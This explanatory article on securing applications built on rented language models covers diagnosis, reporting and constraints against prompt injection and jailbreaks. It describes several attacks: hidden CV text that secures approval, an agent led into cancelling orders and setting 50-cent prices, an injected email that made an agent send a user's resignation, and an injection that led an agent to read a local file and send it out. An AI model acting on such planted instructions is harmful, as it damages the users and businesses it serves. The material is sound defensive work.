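# Limiting the attack surface of an application when its developer cannot retrain the language model

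## Who can change what in an application built on someone else's model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a capable model costs so much that most firms rent one instead. Their software sends text to the model through an API (an interface for other programs) and receives text back.

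A developer who rents a model can fix some problems but must leave others to the provider. Suppose a small firm sells recruiters an assistant that reads CVs, scores them and emails candidates. The firm sees in its logs that CVs with a certain kind of hidden text keep getting top marks. The cause is how the model treats text, which depends on weights the firm cannot change. The firm can report the problem and wait, or switch the assistant off. It can also change the software around the model without anyone's help.

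The provider is the company that trains a model and can change its weights, such as OpenAI for GPT-5.6. The recruitment firm is a system developer because it builds an application on a model it cannot retrain. The application's attack surface consists of the inputs, functions, data and outbound channels that an attacker can use. In the firm's application, these are the CV upload page, the candidate database and the assistant's ability to send email.

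In a jailbreak, someone writes an input that makes the model produce what the provider trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get the model to write a threatening letter by presenting the request as part of a play script. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's software beyond being able to submit a job application.

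The firm can use constraints or filters against either attack. A constraint uses ordinary code or permissions to limit what reaches the model or what the model can read, do or send. For example, the mail server might accept messages from the assistant only when they go to an applicant for the current vacancy. A filter is a rule or classifier that tries to recognise an attack or a harmful output, such as a program that scans CVs for sentences resembling commands. Filters miss some of these and flag some harmless content. The mail rule does not assess the CV, so clever wording in a CV cannot bypass it.

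### The six layers

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) mapped where safeguards can go. They argued that the simplest useful application, which has only an interface and a model, cannot count as robust because simple variations of known attacks succeed too often against a bare model. Their fuller design has five layers that text passes through and a sixth that manages the others. The last column below assumes a system developer with only API access.

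| Layer | Safeguards that fit there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface | Logins, CAPTCHAs, character limits, warnings to users | System developer |
| 2. Input checks | Input filters, preprocessing, standing instructions to the model, a second model as judge | System developer |
| 3. Model | Adversarial training, unlearning, reinforcement learning from human feedback | Provider |
| 4. Output checks | Keyword filters, postprocessing, human review, a second model as judge | System developer |
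| 5. Downstream use | Confidence levels, tools for verifying output and flagging errors, sandboxes | System developer, with users and the owners of connected systems |
| 6. Reasoning and reporting | Evaluating safeguards over time, setting rules, collecting bug reports, reporting incidents | System developer for the application, provider for the model |

The sixth layer exists because a frozen model becomes less safe as attackers find new ways to exploit it, even though its weights do not change. Momcilovic and colleagues argue that nobody can even approximate the attack surface of such a model in advance. Close analysis is expensive and explains little, system developers mostly have only black-box access, and there are too many possible combinations of inputs, outputs and connected components for anyone to know what the safeguards cover.

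A provider may control some of the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes classifiers that Anthropic runs around Fable 5 to catch requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request automatically goes to an older model, but this does not happen by default over the API. A developer therefore inherits some input and output checks that it cannot tune, and cannot assume that the API behaves like the provider's consumer product.

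The same document shows how much the second layer can do. Before release, Anthropic found that Fable 5 handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm somewhat worse than its predecessors. The company rewrote the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions that precede a user's text, rather than hold the model back for more training. The model then responded appropriately in 96% of test conversations on claude.ai, against 58% over the API with no system prompt (the margins of error were 6 and 14 points). The new instructions did less to correct one fault, the endorsement of self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic listed for future training. It also urged developers on the API to add comparable safeguards.

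Layer five matters more now than the 2024 examples suggest. Those examples mostly concern harmful text or code reaching a user, whereas many current applications are agents, which call tools and take actions. David C says a prompt injection against an agent could do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of a model trained to attack other models, includes a small example involving an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT‑Red got the live agent to cancel another customer's order, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed, and to cut an expensive item already in stock to the same price. A higher minimum price would have reduced the loss whatever the model did, and an application's developer can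 make that kind of change in an afternoon.

### Why weights cannot be patched like code

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by finding the faulty lines, editing them and rerunning the tests, and a good edit stops every exploit that depended on those lines. A model's tendency to obey instructions found in CVs cannot be fixed this way, because it comes from a great many weights acting together, and those weights also produce the behaviour that customers pay for. The provider instead trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, then tests how far the change extends.

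Google trained its Gemini models to resist injected instructions, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. The researchers concluded that injections work mainly because the model confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data. They wrote varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email, then generated thousands of successful injections. They paired these with responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Google used these pairs, along with reinforcement learning, to train Gemini 2.5.

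The training cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts containing injections tuned against Gemini 2.0. The team then ran adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. It optimised these against Gemini 2.5 itself to extract a user's passport number. TAP, an automated search for persuasive natural-language injections, succeeded 99.8% of the time through Gemini 2.0's email function and 53.6% of the time through Gemini 2.5's. Through the calendar function, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, TAP's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%, while that of an attack using strings of random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero. The training had therefore carried over to an unfamiliar tool for the token attack but hardly at all for TAP. The researchers noted that they would have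 overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Providers have since done much better than those numbers. OpenAI reports that one class of direct injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against automated attackers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The gains are less consistent for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which succeed more often than direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a challenge in which 6,000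 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email agent. He agreed that training has made injection much harder, but still advised against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

A fix to the model itself is worth having, and often worth waiting for. But the provider decides when to attempt it and which attacks to train against, and the work can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with as much as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. The fix also tends to arrive in a new model version, along with that version's other changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's own tests in September 2026, its later model Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent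 Claude models. Such side effects don't always occur; OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for them and found its normal capabilities unaffected.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using small patches to improve a model's behaviour without retraining it. Providers could ship these between major versions, which the paper says often appear only once or twice a year (OpenAI's releases in 2026 came faster). Each patch is a learned prefix, a matrix of numbers placed before the user's input. Training adjusts only the prefix and leaves the model's weights frozen. The prefix is trained first to make the model reproduce the answers of a safer reference model, and then to make it favour those answers over the original model's. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count. In tests on toxic language and gender bias, patched models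 came close to versions that had undergone full safety training, while a written instruction to respond safely did little.

The recruitment firm cannot use this method, though. The prefix is added after the software has converted words into embeddings, the vectors on which the model computes, and an API that accepts only text provides no way to do that. A provider could install the prefix, as could a developer who runs an open model on its own machines. The prefix is also trained on examples, so anyone who installs it still has to test which attacks it covers.

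### The virtual patch, and where the comparison fails

Companies have long run software that they cannot fix. When a flaw appears in it, they add another safeguard, which security engineers call a compensating control. For web applications, this is usually a virtual patch. The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, defines a virtual patch as an enforcement layer that prevents and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. The layer inspects traffic on its way to the application and blocks the attack without changing the flawed code. OWASP gives third-party code that the user cannot modify as one reason to use a virtual patch. The main advantage is speed, since OWASP would rather halve the exposure in ten minutes than remove it in 48 hours.

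OWASP's worked example concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data. The vulnerable field, in an online shop's software, should hold only a whole number. One virtual patch accepts only digits, which makes it a constraint in the sense used above. Another is a filter that rejects the quotation mark used in the published attack. The filter is quicker to devise than the constraint but easier to evade.

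*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases the duration of such measures on whether a patch is expected. If it is, perhaps within days or months, the organisation applies an emergency mitigation, such as switching off a feature or isolating a machine, and sets dates for installing the patch and removing the mitigation. If no patch will ever come, the organisation needs long-term safeguards and a periodic check on whether they still suffice and whether the system is still worth running.

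Much of this also applies to language models, but they have no equivalent of parameterised queries, which programmers can use to eliminate SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never treats a user's data as a command. David C points out that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it processes both as text from which it predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The 2026 results make that prospect less alarming than it was when he wrote, but this kind of training makes attacks less likely to succeed without separating instructions from data.

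A CV can't be protected by a rule like digits-only either, because nobody can list the valid forms of free text. An attacker can reword an instruction without limit, so checks on wording can't catch every attack. Hard rules work better when they limit what the model may do, so David C favours deterministic safeguards on a system's actions over attempts to keep malicious content out.

Vulnerabilities in language models are also less well documented. OWASP tells defenders to record a vulnerability's public identifier, the affected versions and the settings that trigger it before they write a virtual patch. Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation*, found no maintained catalogue of such details for language models. The recruitment firm may therefore not know whether other customers have met the same attack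 or whether a fix is coming. Without that information, it cannot tell which of Souppaya and Scarfone's two situations it is in, and has to plan for the possibility that a temporary measure becomes permanent.

When an engineer controls the model, that second 2024 paper suggests adding a crude input filter immediately, then running experiments to tune it, and retraining the model last, which is arguably more secure but slower and costlier. A developer with only API access cannot retrain the model. Momcilovic and colleagues address that case in their paper on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the developer can observe an attack pattern but only the provider could train the model against it, the developer should add constraints that at least limit the attack surface. Those constraints stay until someone can formulate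 an updated strategy and a defeater, which is a reason or finding that overturns a claim in the argument.

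## Confirming that only the model's provider can fix the flaw

The recruitment firm has so far assumed that the model caused the top marks, but the firm's own software also handled those CVs. A converter turned each PDF into plain text and kept words that human readers could not see, a template pasted the text into a prompt, and other code extracted the model's score and showed it to a recruiter. A fault in any of these could leave the same traces in the logs, and the firm could repair it without the provider's help. To find out whether the fault is in its software or the model, the firm can reproduce the attack, repeat it without its own code, and then try it on other models.

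### Reproducing the attack

The firm should work on a copy of the application, with invented candidates and with email switched off. It needs the exact text its software sent to the API, because the CV alone doesn't show everything the model received. It also needs the model's version identifier, the definitions of any tools, the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each token is) and everything the API returned, including any notice that a provider's classifier had intervened.

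Because of the randomness, a single run proves little. If the hidden text works on one attempt in ten, the chance of seeing no success in ten runs is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so the firm could easily conclude that it had imagined the problem. After 30 runs the chance falls to about 4%. The firm should therefore send the CV dozens of times and record how often the hidden text works. It should also send the same CV without the hidden text as a control. The text is having an effect if the average mark is nine with it and six without it, but if the mark is nine both times, the candidate may just be good.

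Reproducing a jailbreak requires more caution, since it can mean generating harmful material. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) warns that probing for harmful outputs violates providers' usage policies, and that the legal protections security researchers usually rely on may not clearly apply. A developer can replay the caught input a few times, and ask the provider before trying variations.

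### Removing the application's code

Next, the firm sends the same material straight to the API from a short script. The script still has to give the model a task, because an injection needs one to hijack. It might contain the CV's text, a one-sentence instruction to score it, and a dummy email tool that writes to a log instead of sending anything.

If the hidden text raises the mark about as often as before, the attack doesn't depend on the application's code, and the firm has good evidence that the flaw is in the model. If the effect disappears, the firm puts the parts back one at a time until it returns. The template might have put the CV in the same block of text as the scoring rules, with nothing to show where the rules ended. A model could easily mistake a sentence from the CV for one of the rules, but the firm can fix that itself by rewriting the template.

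The result can mislead in either direction. Sometimes the application's prompt has been suppressing a flaw, so the bare model behaves worse than the application does. Fable 5, for example, handled conversations about self-harm much better with claude.ai's system prompt than with no system prompt. The provider's own classifiers may also block a direct request or pass it to a different model, so the model may appear to resist an attack when a classifier actually intervened. The firm should therefore log which model answered.

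### Trying other versions and other providers

The firm then runs its script against earlier and later versions of the same model, and against other providers' models. If the attack works only on the newest version, the provider probably introduced the problem with its last update. If it works on all the models, the cause is more likely a weakness that language models share.

CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, published a note on two jailbreaks that each worked on several vendors' products. The first nested one fictional scenario inside another and worked on the products of eight vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The second alternated between ordinary and forbidden questions and worked on the products of all eight except Meta. A customer who switched from one of these vendors to another would still have been exposed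 to the first jailbreak, and would have avoided the second only by switching to Meta.

An attack's failure on another model is weaker evidence than its success. Attackers tune their wording to the model they target, so a text that fails on a second model may succeed once reworded. The firm should try several rewordings before it concludes that the second model resists the attack.

| What the tests show | Where the cause lies | What the developer can do |
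|---|---|---|
| The attack works in the application but fails in direct calls, even over many runs | The application's code or prompt | Fix it |
| It works in direct calls, but on one version only | That version of the model | Report it and consider another version |
| It works in direct calls on several providers' models | A weakness common to language models | Report it and plan for constraints that may have to stay |
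| It works in direct calls, but does damage only through a permission the application grants | Both | Report the flaw and cut the permission |

Agents usually belong in the last row. The AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office is one example, because the model obeyed an attacker and the software allowed a price of 50 cents. The recruitment firm may belong there too. Only the provider can fix the model's tendency to obey text in a CV, but if the firm's software automatically invites high-scoring candidates to interview, the firm chose that design.

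### What "cannot retrain" can mean

Most developers have no access to the weights. They can change their prompts, choose among the available models and versions, limit what the model can do in their application, and report the flaw to the provider.

Some providers also sell a fine-tuning service, in which they train a private copy of the model on examples the customer uploads. The customer doesn't get the weights and has little choice of training method. The recruitment firm could upload several hundred CVs with planted instructions, each paired with an honest score. This might well reduce the problem but probably wouldn't end it. Google trained Gemini on thousands of successful injections, and one kind of attack still got through an unfamiliar tool almost every time. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also weaken a model's other safety training, and the firm would have to repeat the work whenever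 the provider retired the underlying version. A fine-tuned copy is best treated as another interim measure, which the firm has to test like any other.

A developer who runs open weights on its own machines could in principle retrain the model, but may lack the data, money or skilled staff. Unlike an API customer, it can still install a learned prefix like the one Arif and colleagues built, and it can keep running one version indefinitely because nobody can withdraw it. But to get a repair, it must wait for the model's maker to publish new weights and then install them. Attackers can also download the same weights and refine their attacks in private. Because its budget is what rules out retraining, this developer should reconsider if the harm grows.

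### When another version or another model is a way out

Providers often sell a model under a general name, which they point at newer versions over time, and also under identifiers for particular versions. A developer can pin a version by requesting its identifier. If the tests show that the attack began working with an update, the developer can return to the last version that resisted it until the provider fixes the flaw. The developer should first check that the older version isn't open to some other attack that the update blocked. Pinning is a temporary measure, because the provider will eventually retire the older version.

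Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the provider can still change the classifiers around them. Pinning also doesn't help if the provider has to withdraw the model.

Moving to another provider can help more, because some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. In more recent tests, which Gray Swan published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 13% of the time against Astra and 44%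 of the time against Neon.

None of these numbers concerns CVs, however. A model can be very good at refusing to discuss nerve agents and still follow instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV. The published rankings suggest which models to try, but the firm has to run its own attack on them. Switching is a workable solution if reworded versions of that attack rarely work on the new model and the new model also ranks ordinary CVs sensibly. The firm would also have to rewrite prompts, agree new terms for handling personal data and repeat its other safety tests. If the attack works on every model the firm could use, switching adds this work without solving the problem.

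### What providers have done about reported flaws

Providers have responded to flaws in very different ways, and the developers who build on their models have not always received the benefit.

OpenAI's response to injections against its Atlas browser came closest to repairing the model itself. Atlas includes an agent that reads web pages and email and clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes how the company found a new class of attack by training a language model to look for attacks. This attacker model drafted an injection, ran it against a simulated copy of the agent, and used a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the draft several times. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the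 email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users.

Those users didn't have to do anything. But the announcement covers only Atlas, so a company running its own browser agent on an OpenAI model could not assume that the model had received the same training. The company also would not have received the changes OpenAI made outside the model, such as those to monitoring and to the safety instructions in the agent's context. It could not easily copy OpenAI's method either, because OpenAI's attacker had access to reasoning that OpenAI doesn't disclose to outsiders. OpenAI also told Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it didn't need, to check its requests for confirmation and to give it narrow tasks. That advice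 works for any agent. OpenAI gave it even though it had just retrained the model, because it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

Anthropic changed the software around Fable 5 in response to a reported bypass, but customers temporarily lost access to the model first. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the US Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)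 explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

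Whether the flaw deserved this response is open to dispute. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the model's special abilities. The comparison is evidence of how much the bypass helped an attacker, but not of where the flaw lay, and it made no difference to customers who had already lost access. If the recruitment firm had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have been without a model for nearly three weeks because of a problem unrelated to CVs. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a second, tested model ready even when the first works well.

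The repair also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones, and it had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. The new classifier flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Over the API, where the fallback to an older model is off by default, coding tools had to handle these refusals themselves. Developers of security products were affected more, because Anthropic says it intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing and exploit development until it has better ways of limiting this work to legitimate users.

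In October 2025, Google declined to treat one attack on Gemini as a security bug. Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail had shown that an email could hide text from its reader, for example in size-zero white type on a white background, and that Gemini would read and act on this text when asked for a summary. The summary might then include a fake warning telling the user to phone the attacker. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google called this social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and left the responsibility with the user.

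After that answer, a developer using Gemini had no fix to wait for, and the practical course was to remove hidden characters with ordinary code before the model saw them. Google's view of related problems seems to have changed little. In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind still excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content from its vulnerability disclosure programme. But Google trains its models against injections in general, so a newer Gemini may resist hidden text even though Google never accepted the report. A developer can check by rerunning its script on each new version.

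A provider can also offer a component that customers have to choose and set up. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain the customer's data. This could suit a recruitment firm, which handles personal data and might otherwise have to choose between privacy and monitoring. But misuse monitoring mainly defends against users who want something harmful from the model, and it might not flag a CV that flatters its author. The firm would need to ask what the component detects and then test it with its own CVs.

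How long an interim measure must last depends partly on which of these responses the provider chooses. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic had a working block in under three weeks in the Fable 5 case, which gives their view some support. But the block covered only one narrow technique, Anthropic was under heavy government pressure, and some harmless requests were disrupted. A provider will probably treat a developer's ordinary injection problem less urgently.

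### Reporting the flaw

A provider's staff have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, so the firm's short script is the most useful thing it can send. The firm should also include the model's version identifier and settings, the dates and request numbers, and whether it used the API directly or through a cloud company. It should give the number of runs in which the attack succeeded, such as 23 of 50 with the hidden text and none of 50 without it. It should describe the method separately from the outputs, because a provider that sees only a bad answer may correct that answer and leave the method working. The firm should replace real candidates' details with invented ones.

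The report should list the other models the attack works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring scheme, treats the number of affected models and vendors as a main component of severity, along with how easily an attacker can adapt the technique to new purposes. Other useful details are whether the technique is already public, whether anyone has used it against real customers, and what interim measures the firm has taken.

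Finding somewhere to send the report can be harder than writing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the channels in August 2026 and found that, among the leading providers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties that paid outsiders for finding flaws that led to outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on unpublished criteria. Anthropic's terms forbade participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent.

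After the suspension, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Anyone could submit without signing an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected providers, but Anthropic paid nothing for reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they got no acknowledgement and had no place to describe a method. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

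The recruitment firm's problem fits none of the bounties, since a CV with hidden text concerns neither weapons nor hacking. Its best route is probably the support or account team it already deals with as a paying customer. If an injection has led to private data leaving the system, the firm should report the leak first, because the programmes that exclude jailbreaks tend to accept conventional security problems such as data theft. The provider may reply that the leak happened in the firm's own application, and the firm can respond with its direct calls to the API.

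Before joining any programme, a developer should check whether its confidentiality terms would allow the developer to warn customers or meet any legal duty to report the incident. An agreement that covers all findings could restrict both. The same terms leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second provider about an attack that works on both providers' models.

CERT/CC is a better route for such attacks, because it can contact several vendors at once and agree a publication date with them. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it is at an early stage and depends on providers being willing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says in its *Progress Update* that member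 firms have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with each other. A report to one company may therefore help to protect another's customers, but the developer who sent it cannot check whether it has.

### How providers grade severity

Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for rating the severity of flaws, to help decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The AI industry had no agreed method for rating jailbreaks when the US government acted against Fable 5. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a scheme called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller draft within days. The scheme scores a jailbreak on four axes.

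| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets and techniques |
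| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort separates knowing the technique from a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental in the model and will take a long time to patch, which leaves a developer relying on interim constraints.

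If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the other axes are not scored. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall over time even if the model doesn't change.

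Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scheme but distrust companies to grade reports about their own products, since admitting to a serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation. The rule against lowering a score only partly limits this problem, because capability gain is a matter of judgement and a company that judges it to be zero has no further scoring to do. They would prefer an independent body to receive and grade reports, set deadlines for fixes and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

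A more basic limitation for system developers is that the scheme measures help with cyberattacks. Hidden text that lifts an unsuitable candidate to the top of a shortlist doesn't help anyone attack computers, so it would rate as CJS-0 even if it worked every time and had corrupted a year of hiring. Breadth wouldn't raise the rating either, because it counts an attacker's tasks and targets, not how many customers' applications are exposed. And Anthropic promised to begin work on mitigations immediately only for the most severe class, giving the example of a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks.

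Work on a common standard has since moved to the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system, which grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. A scale based on added capability will still tend to rank a manipulated CV near the bottom. The firm should therefore state the damage in its own terms, such as the number of applications affected and the decisions recruiters made based on false marks, and should not base its plans on the grade it receives.

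## Choosing which paths from attacker to harm to cut

A developer who has traced a flaw to the model and reported it still has to keep the flaw from doing damage. The recruitment firm's assistant has few tools, so a better example here is an email assistant that an online shop uses for customer service.

This assistant reads each customer's email and any attachment. It can open web pages, such as a courier's tracking page, and look up orders in a database that holds every customer's name, address and purchases. It can also send replies to any address and issue refunds. Staff watch its work on a console that shows links as plain text but automatically loads any image the assistant puts in a message.

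An attacker can steal customer data through the assistant only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model reads customers' orders, and the data leaves the shop's systems. If the developer reliably blocks any one of these steps, the theft fails even when the model obeys the attacker.

### Drawing the map

The developer first lists where an attacker's text can enter, what private data the model can read, what actions it can take, and how information can leave. The tool definitions, the application's credentials and its network logs are better guides to these than a design diagram, which may be out of date. Researchers who trace data through agents use the terms source and sink. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a source is a tool call whose output reaches the model and may carry an attacker's data, and a sink is a tool call whose input can cause side effects, such as running code or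 leaking data.

The shop's assistant has three entries (email, attachment and web page), one private source (the orders) and one dangerous action (the refund). Its three outward channels are sending mail, fetching a page and loading an image in the console. The last two are easy to miss because they look like ways of reading, but each sends a web address to a server, and the model can write that address. If an injected instruction gets the model to put a customer's details in an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read them in the server's logs.

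Each leak path runs from one of three entries through the order database to one of three outward channels, so there are 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 leak paths. Each refund path runs from one of the three entries to the refund function, so there are three refund paths.

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler recommends setting this out as a grid, with the model's inputs along one side, the destinations of its output along the other, and the possible attack in each cell. He also proposes imagining that an attacker has replaced the model and asking what that person could do with its tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could email themselves the whole order database and refund every order. With this test, the developer doesn't have to guess which of an attacker's instructions the model would follow.

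Untrusted information can come from less obvious places than an inbox. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) includes an agent's memory and the model's own outputs among them. Memory can also leak private data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads one user's budget and later reveals it to a different user. The shop's assistant keeps no memory between emails, but the shop would have to redraw the map if it added memory.

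Paths can also run through a combination of tools that look harmless separately. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent with one tool server that fetched web pages and another that converted files to a simple text format. Hidden instructions on a page got the agent to read a local file with the converter and send the contents out over the network. Each action was valid, so a reviewer checking the tools one at a time would have approved them all.

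### When one cut is enough

*Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes the argument for a single cut. Suppose a checkpoint examines every action an agent attempts, and each prohibited outcome requires certain pairs of actions. The paper proves that if the checkpoint forbids at least one required pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes, because the checkpoint would refuse whichever action in the pair came second. The shop could therefore let the assistant look up orders or fetch pages, but not both while handling one email.

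The guarantee holds only if the list of forbidden pairs is complete, the rules stay fixed during a session, and the checkpoint handles one request at a time. If the checkpoint handled several requests at once, two agents working in parallel might each get half of a forbidden pair approved. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. For example, a shop that forgot about image loading would forbid the wrong pairs, or too few.

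A harm can also have several complete paths, and the developer has to cut all of them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply stops the agent from sending data in replies, but not through another channel it may use. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

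Mapping the paths from attacker to harm helps less against jailbreaks, because the harm is often the text the model writes for the person who asked. The whole path then lies within one conversation, and the developer may have little to cut except the range of answers the application can give.

### What attack-surface measures can and cannot offer

Engineers were reducing attack surfaces long before they had to secure language models. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) advised installing only the features people need, so that less code is open to future attacks. Howard, Pincus and Wing then scored the attack surface of Windows in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They listed 20 kinds of feature that attackers were likely to use, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each instance a weight and added up the weights. An open socket counted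 for 1.0, and a background service counted for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and another 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights.

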